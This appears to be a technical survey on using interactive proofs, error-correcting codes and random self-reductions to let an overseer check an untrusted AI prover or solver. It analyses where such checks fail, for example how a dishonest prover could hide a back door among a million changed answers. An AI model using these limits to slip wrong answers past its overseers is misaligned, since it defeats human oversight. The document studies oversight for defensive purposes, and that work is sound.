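A theorem relativizes if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, which matters for oversight when the oracle is a person, whose judgment the overseer cannot write down as a formula.

The proof fails at the last step of sum-check, where the overseer evaluates the formula at a random point. Suppose the formula contains the judgment "an expert would call this contract misleading if x and y were true". The expert can consider the four combinations of true and false, but the overseer needs a value for x = 5 and y = 3, which the expert can't give.

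A cleverer protocol would not solve the problem for every computation. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ questions for the expert, and the prover claims that the expert would answer "no" to all of them. Suppose also that a protocol lets an honest prover convince the overseer when this claim is true. Now change one answer, chosen at random, to "yes". A dishonest prover can behave exactly as the honest one did before the change, and the overseer notices a difference only if it asks the expert the changed question. If it asks a million questions, the chance that it asks the changed one is less than 10⁻²⁴, so it accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one.

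The failure also extends beyond specially constructed oracles. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proved that, for almost all oracles, IP differs from PSPACE and does not even contain coNP. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan that rules out efficient checking of all computations with an oracle. According to Guan and colleagues, results of this kind hold even if the overseer needs protection only from dishonest provers with limited computing power.

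Some interactive proofs do relativize. Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *A Relativizing MIP for BQP*, give one with isolated provers for every problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently. It remains open whether a single prover is enough when there is an oracle. The paper suggests that relativization could be a proxy for the honest prover's efficiency, which would connect the two obstacles to using these proofs for oversight.

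In *Algebrization*, Aaronson and Wigderson identified what the proof of IP = PSPACE needs to work with an oracle. The overseer would need access to a low-degree extension of the oracle, a polynomial over a finite field that gives the oracle's answers when all its inputs are 0 or 1. The overseer uses it only in the final step, to evaluate the formula at the random point. A result that still holds with this access is said to algebrize, and IP = PSPACE does. Human judgment comes with no such extension, and constructing one would defeat the purpose. If the questions have 20 yes-or-no features, the simplest extension's value at a typical random point is a weighted sum of all 1,048,576 answers, so the overseer would have to ask the person every question to compute that one value.

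### Computations that tolerate a few changed answers

A debate between two models can restore the PSPACE result for any oracle, but the overseer must assume that one of them argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues instead keep a single prover, who may be dishonest, and restrict the computation or the oracle.

Chen and colleagues require the computation to be ε-robust on every input, meaning that it tolerates changes to a fraction ε of the answers. Guan and colleagues later used ε-robustness with rewinding, but they need it only for the input under examination. When a computation chooses its later questions using earlier answers, one changed answer can lead to different questions. Those questions then receive the oracle's true answers, and only deliberately changed answers count toward ε.

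In the simplest case, the input alone determines all the questions. The prover works out the complete record of questions and answers, and the overseer runs an interactive proof of proximity. In such a proof, the overseer reads only a few entries of a long record, and rejects with high probability if the record differs in many places from every record that would support the claim. The overseer doesn't have the record, so it gets the entries from the prover. It asks the oracle whether the answers are right, and uses an ordinary interactive proof to check that the questions follow from the input. Entries that pass both checks almost certainly belong to the true record. If the claimed output is false, robustness means that the true record differs in many places from every record that would support it, so the overseer rejects with high probability.

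When later questions depend on earlier answers, the overseer has to check the record one level at a time. The prover could then switch between several slightly different records to suit the overseer's questions. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues have the prover first send a checksum for each level, a short summary that distinguishes any two records close to the true one.

With one level, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the overseer asks the oracle about 1/ε questions and takes about εℓD + 1/ε + n steps, where ℓ is the number of oracle questions in the computation, D is its depth and n is the length of the input. A larger ε reduces the number of questions the overseer asks the oracle but adds to the other work. The overseer can choose a smaller ε, because a computation that tolerates changes to 1% of the answers also tolerates changes to 0.1%. If the computation has a million questions,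 1/ε is 100 and εℓ is 10,000 when ε is 1%, and both are 1,000 when ε is 0.1%.

A cryptographic version removes this trade-off. The prover commits to its record with a hash function, proves that the record leads to the claimed output, and then reveals 2/ε random entries for the overseer to check with the oracle. If ε is 1%, the overseer asks 200 questions and misses a record with more than 1% false answers at most 13.5% of the time. Repeating the protocol lowers that chance. Apart from logarithmic factors, the overseer's time no longer grows with the depth or the number of oracle questions. However, the guarantee holds only if the prover cannot break the cryptography.

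Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for computations that rely on human judgment, since people make mistakes and a sound conclusion should not depend on a few of their answers. They suggest that designers could make many tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would help with random mistakes, but not with the search for a single back door in a million lines of code. If the computation asks 101 people about each line and takes the majority, changing 51 of the 101 million answers is enough to hide a back door in one line. The computation is therefore robust only for ε up to about one in two million, so the overseer would need to check about four million answers, more than the one million needed to ask one expert about every line.

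### Oracles that are polynomials

Chen and colleagues' other condition requires the oracle itself to be a low-degree polynomial over a large finite field, and the overseer must be able to query it at any point in the field. Aaronson and Wigderson's extension provides that kind of access. The condition places no limit on how much the output depends on single answers.

The prover encodes the computation's questions in a polynomial G, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. It encodes the answers in another polynomial, F, and commits to both cryptographically. It then proves that the computation, run with these questions and answers, gives the claimed output. Finally, the overseer draws a random field element u, has the prover reveal F(u) and G(u), and asks the oracle whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u). If any recorded answer is false, F differs from the polynomial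 of true answers and agrees with it at only a small fraction of points.

The overseer therefore needs only one oracle query, however many the computation makes. With a million queries in the computation, an oracle of degree 100 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a false record passes this check with probability below 10⁻³⁰. The honest prover does much more work, since it may need 100 million oracle queries to construct F.

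Chen and colleagues suggest databases as an application, because any database has a low-degree extension. Someone the overseer trusts still has to compute the extension's value at G(u), a point nobody knows in advance. For a database, this computation is mechanical, though it may take a pass through all the entries. For human judgment, it would require first collecting the person's answer to every possible question.

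In both settings, the overseer needs a description of the computation it wants to check, even if the overseer is too slow to run it. Chen and colleagues list verifying tasks without such a description as an open problem. Someone who asks an AI model whether a new research plan is safe usually lacks one, because nobody has written down which expert judgments would settle the question or how to combine them.

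## How much redundancy correction requires

A corrector can replace a wrong answer only if the solver's other answers contain the same information. Coding theory measures how much redundancy this takes. It treats a function as a table of its answers to every possible question. For f(x) = 3x modulo 11, the table is 0, 3, 6, 9, 1, 4, 7, 10, 2, 5, 8. There are about 285 billion ways to fill eleven entries with numbers from 0 to 10, but only eleven of these tables belong to linear functions, one for each multiplier. Any two of the eleven differ everywhere except at 0.

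A set of tables, any two of which differ in many places, is an error-correcting code, and each table is a codeword. Engineers protect data with such codes by turning a message of k symbols into a longer codeword of n symbols. In self-correction, the codeword is the table of true answers, and the solver is a damaged copy of it. The error rate is the fraction of damaged entries, and the message is whatever distinguishes f from the other functions in its family, here the multiplier 3. An ordinary decoder reads the whole copy, but a self-corrector reads only a few entries to recover one, which coding theorists call local correction.

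### Independent answers

Suppose N yes-or-no questions have unrelated answers, so that any of the 2ᴺ tables of answers could be the true one. A solver is right about every question except x, where it answers "yes" and the truth is "no". In another possible world, the answer to x is "yes" and everything else is the same, so this solver is right about everything. A corrector gets the same answers from the solver in both worlds, so it returns "yes" with the same probability in both. If it is right more than half the time in one world, it is wrong more than half the time in the other. More queries don't help, even though the solver makes only one mistake.

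*Lower Bounds for Adaptive Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes* (Goldberg, Gur and Saraogi, 2026) uses a more general argument based on Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess a message from partial information. To recover a million independent bits with a 1% chance of error on each, a decoder needs at least 919,000 bits of information about them.

The corrector needs some redundancy however many queries it makes. If it tolerates an error rate of 1%, any two possible tables of answers must differ on more than 2% of the questions, since otherwise a solver could be within 1% of both. So any 2% of the answers must follow from the other 98%.

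Copying each answer is not enough to correct errors, because an adversary can change every copy of one answer and leave the rest of a long table alone. The renumbered graphs that Nareddy and Mishra use are copies in this sense.

### Two codes that allow local correction

Jonathan Katz and Luca Trevisan formally defined locally decodable codes in 2000. *Relaxed vs. Full Local Decodability with Few Queries* (Grigorescu, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) defines them by the number of queries q, the fraction δ of damaged entries that the decoder tolerates, and the length n of the codeword for a message of length k. A code is locally decodable if a randomized decoder can recover any symbol of the message with probability well above one half by reading at most q entries of the codeword, whenever at most a fraction δ of the entries are damaged. It is locally correctable if the decoder can recover any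 entry of the codeword under the same conditions.

A self-corrector must be able to recover the correct answer to every question in the table, since the overseer may ask any of them. Decoding would be enough if the overseer cared about just k particular questions and used the others only as redundancy.

A longer codeword for stored data takes up more space. A solver's table of answers doesn't have to be stored, so its length instead measures how constrained the function must be. Only k of the n answers can be chosen freely, and those k determine the rest.

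The Hadamard code turns a k-bit message into 2ᵏ bits, one for each possible selection of message bits. Each entry is 1 if the selected bits include an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. For the message 101, the entries for selections 000 through 111, in numerical order, are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. This is the table of a linear function from bit strings to bits, so the two-query linear corrector works on it.

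To recover the first message bit, the decoder picks a random selection, reads its entry, and reads the entry for the same selection with the first bit added or removed. There are four such pairs: 000 and 100, 001 and 101, 010 and 110, and 011 and 111. The two entries in each pair differ because the first message bit is 1. If the entry for 100 is damaged, the other three pairs still give the right result. Since the pairs don't overlap, an adversary has to damage a quarter of the table to spoil half the pairs.

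With k = 20, the codeword has 1,048,576 entries. Twenty of them are the individual bits of the message. The other 1,048,556 are combinations of those bits and add no new information.

The Reed-Muller code corresponds to the corrector for polynomials. Its message consists of the (m + d)!/(m! d!) coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most d in m variables, and its codeword lists the polynomial's values at every point over a finite field. As *Relaxed Locally Correctable Codes with Improved Parameters* (2020) notes, two different codewords over a field of size F agree on at most a fraction d/F of their entries. To recover an entry, the decoder reads the values at d + 1 points on a random line through it.

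*Breaking the quadratic barrier for 3-LCCs over the Reals* (2013) credits Lipton, and Beaver and Feigenbaum, with realizing that these codes are locally correctable. The table of all 10 by 10 permanents modulo 13 is one codeword. It has about 10¹¹¹ entries, but a polynomial of degree 10 in 100 variables has only about 5 × 10¹³ coefficients, so fewer than one entry in 10⁹⁷ can be chosen freely.

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Smooth 3-LCCs and Sharp Bounds for Designs* (2024) describes a version whose entries are single bits. It uses certain polynomials of degree 2 over the field with four elements, chosen so that the four values on any line add up to zero. Each value is therefore the sum of the other three, and this still holds after the values are turned into bits. With ten variables, the table has 1,048,576 entries, the same as the Hadamard code for 20 bits, but it encodes a 56-bit message.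 Correcting an entry takes three queries, one more than the Hadamard code needs.

### Why few queries require long codewords

No code can be locally decoded with one query once the message exceeds some fixed length. To tolerate damage, a one-query decoder must spread its reads for each message bit over many entries, so each of these entries must carry information about that bit on its own. But one entry can't carry much information about many independent bits. Goldwasser and Micali's single-query reduction works because the identities it uses leave only two possible tables, so the whole table contains one bit of information.

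With two queries, the length of the codeword must grow exponentially with the length of the message. Iordanis Kerenidis and Ronald de Wolf proved this in 2004 with an argument from quantum information. The Hadamard code is therefore as short as possible, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

For any fixed number of queries, q, an argument like Katz and Trevisan's shows why most of a large table must be redundant. Kothari and Manohar (2023), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linear 3-Query Locally Correctable Codes*, explain that any linear correctable code can be put into a form where many non-overlapping groups of q entries each determine the same entry. Together, the groups cover a fixed fraction of the table.

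Suppose a table has a million one-bit entries, and each entry has 100,000 such groups of three. If we reveal a random 5% of the true table, each group has a one in 8,000 chance of being fully revealed. An average of 12.5 groups per entry are then fully revealed, and the chance that an entry has none is below one in 200,000. About 50,000 revealed entries are therefore enough to work out almost all the others. By Fano's inequality, the table can't contain many more than 50,000 independent bits.

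For three queries, this reasoning gives a lower bound of about k³ᐟ² on the length, which *Exponential Lower Bounds for 2-query Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes* (2026) attributes to Katz and Trevisan. Kerenidis and de Wolf raised the bound to nearly k² in 2004, and Omar Alrabiah, Venkatesan Guruswami, Pravesh Kothari and Peter Manohar raised it to nearly k³ in 2022. Grigorescu and colleagues still gave that as the best lower bound for decodable codes in November 2025.

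### Decoding the message but not the whole table

The shortest known three-query decodable codes are much longer than k³ but much shorter than Reed-Muller codes. Sergey Yekhanin found the first such codes in 2008, assuming that there are infinitely many Mersenne primes, which are primes one less than a power of two. Klim Efremenko removed the assumption in 2009. The length of Efremenko's codes grows faster than any power of k, but its logarithm grows more slowly than any power of k.

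Efremenko's construction assigns two vectors, uᵢ and vᵢ, to each message symbol xᵢ, with arithmetic modulo 511 = 7 × 73. The dot product uⱼ·vᵢ is 0 when j = i and one of three nonzero values otherwise. The codeword's entry at a point w is the sum of xⱼγ^(uⱼ·w) over all j, where γ is a fixed element of a field with 512 elements.

To recover xᵢ, the decoder picks a random w and reads the entries at a few points w + tvᵢ. Moving along vᵢ leaves the term for xᵢ unchanged and multiplies each other term by a power of γ that depends on its dot product. The decoder then takes a weighted sum of the entries that cancels every term except the one for xᵢ. Cancelling three possible values would ordinarily take four entries, but Efremenko found weights that need only three.

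A locally decodable code allows any symbol of the message to be recovered from a few queries to a corrupted table, while a locally correctable code allows this for every entry in the table. Kothari and Manohar proved in 2023 that a linear three-query correctable code over a small field must have length at least 2 to the power ck¹ᐟ⁸, where k is the message length and c is a positive constant. Some three-query decodable codes are shorter than this for long messages, so the result gave the first strong separation between decodable and correctable codes for any fixed number of queries above two.

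*Near-Tight Bounds for 3-Query Locally Correctable Binary Linear Codes via Rainbow Cycles* (2024) gave a bound within a small factor of the true limit for these binary codes. Dvir reports in *Constant query LCCs over the reals* (2026) that Oliver Janzer and Manohar have now removed that factor. Such a code of length n can have at most a constant multiple of (log n)² free bits, which Reed-Muller codes achieve.

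The limits for more queries are much looser. *A Short Proof and Generalization of the Rainbow Cycle Theorem* (Lin, 2026) proves that a binary linear code with r queries has at most about n to the power 1 - 2/(r - 1) free bits. For five queries the limit is about √n, while Reed-Muller codes have only about (log n)⁴ free bits.

### New codes found with AI

Gupte and Ragavan (2026), in *Exponentially Fewer-Server PIR from Sparser S-Decoding Polynomials*, reduce the number of queries that codes like Efremenko's need. GPT-5.5 Pro found the main result and its proof in a conversation with them. They state the result in terms of private information retrieval, in which a user reads one entry of a database held by several servers without revealing to any one server which entry it is. Each server corresponds to one query. At one level of communication, their method needs nine servers, while the previous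 best needed 81. The general result depends on a conjecture about prime numbers, but they prove the cases up to 15 servers without it. The resulting code has a drawback for an overseer because each entry is an enormous symbol instead of a short answer.

In November 2026, Dvir described a code found by ChatGPT Astra that disproved a conjecture Dvir had made in 2016. The conjecture was that a correctable code over the real numbers could not have both a fixed number of queries and an unlimited number of free values. The new code uses parabolas instead of lines, because no finite set of points in a high-dimensional real space has enough lines that pass through several of its points.

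To correct a linear function of ten variables at a point P on a grid of whole numbers, the decoder reads the function at three points on a parabola P + zA + z²B, where z = 1/481, 1/483 and 1/485. It chooses A at random and then calculates a B that puts all three points on the grid. Along the parabola the function is a quadratic in z, so the three values determine its value at z = 0, the point P. The decoder tolerates damage to one entry in 24. Bafna and colleagues showed that linear functions on strings of 0s and 1s need more and more queries as the number of variables grows. Their result doesn't apply here because each coordinate ranges over about 6.6 trillion whole numbers.

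The method needs exact answers. The three readings are so close together that the recovery rule gives them weights of about 28,920, -58,322 and 29,403. An error of 0.001 in each could change the result by more than 100. Dvir notes that any such code must have weights that grow without limit.

### More free answers, more queries

A fixed share of the table can be free if the number of queries grows with the table's length. Swastik Kopparty, Or Meir, Noga Ron-Zewi and Shubhangi Saraf built such correctable codes, with a number of queries that grows more slowly than any positive power of n. *High Rate Efficient Local List Decoding from HDX* (2026) gives a list-decoding version with a similar number of queries. *Amortized Locally Decodable Codes* (2025) explains that no code can combine a fixed share of free entries, a fixed number of queries and a fixed tolerated error rate. It studies decoders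 that recover many symbols at once with shared queries, which reduces the number of queries needed per symbol.

### Decoders that may refuse

Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues introduced relaxed decoders in 2004. A relaxed decoder must return the right symbol if the codeword is undamaged. If the codeword is damaged, the decoder must, with high probability, either return the right symbol or refuse to answer. The first condition rules out a decoder that always refuses.

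*Relaxed Locally Correctable Codes* (Gur, Ramnarayan and Rothblum, 2020) describes a simple version of the original construction. The first half of the codeword contains copies of an ordinary encoding of the message. The second half contains, for each message bit, a proof that the bit belongs to that encoding. A verifier can check each proof by reading a few places. If someone changes a message bit, it no longer fits the rest of the encoding, so its proof will probably fail the check and the decoder will refuse to answer.

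With q queries, where q is a large enough constant, the codeword's length is only about k to the power 1 + c/q, for some constant c. In November 2026 Goldberg and colleagues proved that no relaxed code can do much better, even if the decoder uses earlier answers to choose later queries. For codes in which a fixed share of the entries can be chosen freely, the best known relaxed decoders need about (log n)² queries, and Goldberg and colleagues' lower bound is roughly log k divided by log log k.

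The option to refuse does not help when the decoder makes very few queries. Two-query relaxed codes must still be exponentially long. Grigorescu and colleagues proved that every linear three-query relaxed code with the usual error bound is also an ordinary decodable code. They also built a 15-query relaxed code that is not decodable in the ordinary sense with any fixed number of queries.

Refusal works well when the overseer has another way to proceed, such as asking a person or postponing a decision. A refusal delays the overseer, while a wrong answer about a back door could cause serious harm. Because the decoder never refuses when the table is undamaged, a refusal also proves that the solver is wrong somewhere. The overseer can make the chance of accepting a wrong answer as small as it wants by repeating the procedure and accepting only a unanimous answer.

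A dishonest solver could still choose which questions go unanswered. Decoders with a fixed number of queries can limit refusals to an arbitrarily small fraction of the message (Goldberg, Gur and Saraogi, 2025, *Nearly Tight Lower Bounds for Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes via Robust Daisies*), but that fraction could include every serious question.

A more accurate solver may also help a relaxed corrector less than an ordinary one. With an ordinary corrector, the chance of a wrong vote falls in proportion to the solver's error rate. Grigorescu and colleagues proved that any linear relaxed code with this property is already an ordinary decodable code.

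### The price of correcting any question

An overseer can correct any answer in a large table with a fixed number of queries only if most of the table is redundant, meaning that those answers can be worked out by combining the others. The permanent has this redundancy because it is a polynomial. For unrelated questions, the overseer has to add it. For example, it could protect 20 unrelated yes-or-no answers with the Hadamard code by choosing random subsets of the questions and asking whether the number of "yes" answers in each subset is odd.

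The guarantee would then require the solver to be right on more than three quarters of the 1,048,576 possible subsets. These combined questions are harder than the original ones. If the solver works out the answers afresh for each combined question, with an independent 5% chance of error on each answer, it will be wrong on about 32% of them. The guarantee would then no longer apply, even though the solver is right 95% of the time when asked any of the 20 questions directly.

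## Which problems can be randomly self-reduced

Some problems already have the redundancy a corrector needs, because their own structure ties each answer to the answers at random points. The simplest known cases come from cryptography and algebra:

| Problem | What the overseer asks | How it recovers the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm: find x, given gˣ | gˣ × gʳ | subtract r |
| RSA inversion: find m, given mᵉ modulo n | mᵉ × rᵉ | divide by r |
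| Quadratic residuosity: is x a square modulo n? | x × s², sometimes also multiplied by a known non-residue | reverse the answer if it used the non-residue |
| Linear functions | x + r and r | subtract one answer from the other |
| Polynomials of degree d, including the permanent | d + 1 points on a random line through x | interpolate |

RSA is a widely used encryption scheme that raises a message m to a public power e, modulo the product of two secret primes. Suppose the modulus is 33, e is 3, and the overseer wants the message whose cube is 31. It draws r = 5, whose cube is 26 modulo 33. It then multiplies 31 by 26, which gives 14 modulo 33, and asks the solver for the cube root of 14. The solver answers 20. Dividing by 5 gives 4, and 4³ = 64, which is 31 modulo 33.

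The overseer can check answers to the first two problems by raising a number to a power, so instead of taking a majority vote, it can draw a new r until an answer passes. If the solver is right on only 1% of random questions, this takes about 100 tries on average. Nobody knows a similar check for quadratic residuosity that works without the secret primes.

All three cryptographic reductions keep the modulus fixed, so they can't correct a solver that fails on every question for one modulus. Nobody knows how to turn an RSA question about a chosen modulus into questions about random ones.

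### Random questions from a different problem

A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of a few given vectors. Finding its shortest nonzero vector seems very hard when the lattice has many dimensions. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai showed that an overseer can solve an approximate version of this problem for every lattice by using a solver that finds short vectors in most lattices from one particular distribution.

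The random lattices are of a special kind, so the overseer tests the solver on one problem and gets guarantees for another. The overseer generates a random lattice from the chosen one and uses the solver's answer to find a shorter vector in the original. It then repeats this with the shorter vectors it has found. Bogdanov and Trevisan, in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, describe public-key cryptosystems that Ajtai, Cynthia Dwork and Oded Regev based on this idea. Breaking them would require solving certain lattice problems in the worst case.

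### Problems above NP

Some much harder problems also have random self-reductions. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved this for the complete problems of PSPACE and of EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. As in Beaver and Feigenbaum's scheme for hiding data, the overseer extends the yes-or-no function to a low-degree polynomial. The difficulty is that the solver answers the original questions, not questions about the polynomial.

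The polynomial's value at any point is a weighted sum of all the original answers. A computer can add the terms one at a time using little memory, so evaluating the polynomial is a PSPACE problem. Every PSPACE problem reduces to any PSPACE-complete problem, so the overseer can translate each query back into ordinary questions. No such translation is known for NP-complete problems, because the sum involves counting, and nobody knows how to count solutions by asking only whether solutions exist.

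Feigenbaum and Fortnow also found a reduction for deciding whether a formula has an odd number of solutions. Arithmetic modulo 2 has too few points for interpolation, so they use a larger field and represent each of its elements as a matrix of 0s and 1s. The solver still only has to decide whether a formula has an odd or even number of solutions.

### Linear problems and mostly wrong solvers

For matrix multiplication, the simple method of splitting both matrices needs a solver that is right on more than seven eighths of random pairs. The 2022 reduction by Asadi and colleagues works with a solver that is right on any fixed fraction of pairs, even 1%. At that accuracy, a corrector that had only the solver's answers could at best produce a list of candidates. But the overseer here also has the matrices, so it can check whether a product is correct.

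Freivalds' algorithm tests whether a matrix C is the product of A and B by drawing a random vector v and comparing Cv with A(Bv). This takes about 3n² multiplications for n by n matrices. If the arithmetic is done modulo 2, a wrong product fails the test at least half the time.

In 2025 Shuichi Hirahara and Nobutaka Shimizu gave a reduction for matrix multiplication that works with solvers that get only a small fraction of the entries right. Over a field with p elements, that fraction must be more than about 1/p, because a solver that always returns zeros gets about 1/p of the entries of a random product right.

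Quantum computers allow similar reductions for multiplying a vector by any fixed matrix. According to *Uniform Quantum Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness of Arithmetized k-Orthogonal Vectors*, a 2024 reduction by Asadi and colleagues takes about T + m³ᐟ² steps, where m is the length of the vector and T is the solver's running time. It works whatever fraction α of the solver's answers are correct, though the number of steps grows as a power of 1/α. In 2026, Asadi, Hirahara and Shimizu lowered this to about m × T¹ᐟ³ steps when T is between m and m³ᐟ² and α is fixed. For a vector with a million entries and a solver that takes a million steps, the total falls from about a billion steps to 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both methods have to query the solver in quantum superposition, which an overseer cannot do if the solver runs on an ordinary computer.

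### Why NP-complete problems probably do not qualify

Each level of the polynomial hierarchy allows one more alternating quantifier in a question. NP, at the first level, contains questions of the form "is there an x such that...", where the rest is quick to check. The second level adds "for every y", and the third adds "there is a z". If the hierarchy collapsed to the third level, every question with a longer fixed series of quantifiers would have an equivalent with three.

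A random self-reduction is non-adaptive if the overseer chooses all its queries before seeing any answers. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that if any NP-complete problem had such a reduction, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. Earlier theorems covered only reductions with one query, or with two uniformly random queries. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's theorem allows any polynomial number of queries, each drawn from any distribution that depends only on the length of the input x.

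The proof turns the reduction into a short way of proving that a formula is unsatisfiable. Suppose the reduction takes a formula x, makes ten queries that are also formulas, and almost never fails when the answers are right. Suppose also that each query is satisfiable half the time. The overseer and an untrusted prover then proceed as follows:

1. The overseer runs the reduction 9,000 times with fresh randomness and sends the prover all 90,000 formulas.
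2. The prover says which formulas are satisfiable and gives a satisfying assignment for each of those.
3. The overseer accepts if the assignments are valid, if more than 3,900 of the 9,000 formulas in each of the ten query positions are satisfiable, and if every run concludes that x is unsatisfiable.

An honest prover will find about 4,500 satisfiable formulas in each position, so it almost always passes when x really is unsatisfiable.

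Now suppose x is satisfiable and the prover tries to hide this. It must give a satisfying assignment for every formula it calls satisfiable, so it can lie only by calling a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. It has to do this at least once in every run, so at least one of the ten positions contains at least 900 lies. To also report more than 3,900 satisfiable formulas in that position, it needs more than 4,800 that really are satisfiable, which is more than 300 above the expected number. By Hoeffding's bound, the chance of this is at most about two in a billion for each position.

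The overseer must know in advance how often the queries are satisfiable. The queries' distribution depends only on the length of x, so one stored number works for every formula of that length. By an earlier theorem, if all unsatisfiable formulas had proofs this short, even if checking them required such stored advice, the hierarchy would collapse to its third level. Sum-check does not have this consequence because it takes many rounds, whereas here the prover sends a single reply.

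The argument depends on every "yes" answer having a short proof. No such proof is known for a claimed value of a large permanent, so a prover could lie in either direction. The theorem therefore does not conflict with Lipton's corrector.

### Correctors that do not fully hide the question

A self-corrector has to work with every solver whose error rate is low enough, but it might do so even if the distribution of its queries depends somewhat on x. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that a non-adaptive self-corrector of this more general kind for an NP-complete problem would also collapse the hierarchy to its third level. Their theorem applies if the corrector tolerates an error rate of at least one over some fixed power of the input length. The overseer may measure that rate over any distribution that a fast program can sample.

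The earlier protocol fails here because the fraction of satisfiable queries can now depend on x, so the overseer can't store it in advance. Bogdanov and Trevisan get around this by separating common queries from rare ones. Suppose the corrector tolerates an error rate of 1% over uniformly random queries, and call a query heavy if the corrector makes it more than 100 times as often as a uniform draw would. Fewer than 1% of queries can be heavy. A solver that answers "no" to all the heavy queries and answers the rest correctly is therefore within the limit, so the corrector has to succeed with it. The overseer can therefore identify the heavy queries with the prover's help and fill in "no" for each.

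The other queries are spread widely enough for the overseer to hide a few among many uniformly random questions, and the prover can't reliably tell them apart. If the prover lies about the hidden queries, it will also lie about many of the random ones, and the overseer knows how many of those should be satisfiable. This lets the overseer estimate the missing fraction and then run a version of Feigenbaum and Fortnow's protocol.

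The theorem also covers reductions whose questions are about a different problem in NP, as Ajtai's are. Cryptographers would like a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on most inputs, to be secure whenever some NP-complete problem is hard in the worst case. By the theorem, no non-adaptive reduction can establish that unless the hierarchy collapses. Ajtai's result does not conflict with the theorem, because his reduction is adaptive and his approximate lattice problem is in both NP and coNP, so it is unlikely to be NP-hard. Nareddy and Mishra's corrector for many NP-complete problems does not conflict with it either, because it handles only errors in random places.

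### What adaptive reductions might do

Much less is known when the overseer can use earlier answers to choose later queries. Feigenbaum and Fortnow extended their theorem to about log n rounds of queries but left longer reductions open. In a longer exchange, an early lie can change the later queries and make more of them satisfiable than usual. The prover can then tell further lies without reporting suspiciously few satisfiable formulas. They estimate that the number of runs the prover can newly spoil doubles each round. With one query per round, that means about 170 million runs for ten rounds and more than 10⁶³ for 100 rounds.

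Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that adaptive reductions can succeed where non-adaptive ones fail. Their examples use a table that contains "no" up to a hidden point and "yes" from there on. Binary search finds that point in a table of a million entries with 20 questions, and the overseer then knows every answer. Under an assumption about very long computations, some problem built from such tables is in NP and has an adaptive random self-reduction but no non-adaptive one. So nobody can settle the open question by showing that every adaptive reduction has a non-adaptive equivalent.

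Binary search satisfies the looser definition of a random self-reduction because its queries do not depend on x. But it corrects a solver poorly, even one with a low error rate over the table, because it always starts at the middle entry. If the solver is wrong only there, the search goes into the wrong half every time.

### Hardness that rests on exact running times

Random self-reductions can also show that a problem needs, say, n² steps on typical inputs as well as on the worst ones. Ball, Rosen and colleagues (2017), in *Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness*, started from three problems that researchers believed they could not solve much faster than by the textbook methods:

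- Orthogonal vectors: given two lists of n bit strings, is there a string in each list such that the two never have a 1 in the same position? (About n² steps.)
- 3SUM: do any three of n given integers add up to zero? (About n² steps.)
- All-pairs shortest paths: what is the shortest route between every two points of a network with n points? (About n³ steps.)

For each problem, they constructed a function whose value on random inputs is about as hard to find as the original problem is to solve in the worst case. For orthogonal vectors, the function is a polynomial that counts the orthogonal pairs. Each pair of strings u and v, one from each list, adds the product of 1 - uᵢvᵢ over all positions i, which is 1 if the strings are orthogonal and 0 otherwise. If one list is 10 and 11 and the other is 01 and 10, only 10 and 01 are orthogonal, so the polynomial equals 1.

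For two lists of about a million 400-bit strings, the polynomial has degree 800, so a corrector needs only thousands of queries, while a direct check would go through about 10¹² pairs. The degree grows so slowly with n that correction hardly changes the exponent of the running time. A solver that was faster than n² by a fixed power of n on random inputs would therefore, with correction, also be faster on every input.

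In a small field, a nonzero count can wrap around to zero. *Uniform Quantum Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness of Arithmetized k-Orthogonal Vectors* deals with this by sampling. For three lists of 1,000 strings, the overseer can work modulo a prime just above a million and also test 2,000 random triples. If more than a million triples are orthogonal, the sample contains at least one of them with probability above 86%. Otherwise the count is smaller than the prime, so the remainder equals the count.

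The original decision problem does not inherit this average-case hardness. Two random strings of 400 bits are orthogonal with probability about 10⁻⁵⁰, so a solver that always answers "no" is almost never wrong on random inputs. Vassilevska Williams and colleagues, in a paper on fine-grained cryptography, call it unclear whether any of the three problems is hard on a natural distribution. *Average-Case Hardness of Parity Problems*, by Dalirrooyfard, Lincoln and colleagues, gives self-reductions for deciding whether the number of orthogonal combinations is odd or even. With k lists, these reductions show only that random instances need time n to the power of some multiple of √k, while the worst case is conjectured to need about nᵏ.

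### After the refutations of October 2026

Two of the three starting conjectures are now known to be false. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Josh Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) solve 3SUM in O(n¹·⁹⁹⁹²) steps and all-pairs shortest paths in O(n²·⁹⁹⁹⁵), for integers of moderate size. Bill Gasarch credits both algorithms to Anthropic in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). For a million integers, the new 3SUM exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, ignoring constants, but the conjecture had ruled out any fixed reduction in the exponent.

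The exponential time hypothesis and its strong form were both refuted later that month. The strong form said that, for formulas with n variables and long enough clauses, no algorithm improves on 2ⁿ steps by a fixed factor in the exponent. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2 to the power O(n log log n/√(log n)) steps for any fixed clause length, which refutes both hypotheses, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation. The savings appear only for enormous formulas. With the hidden constant set to 1, OpenAI's bound is still 2ⁿ at 65,536 variables.

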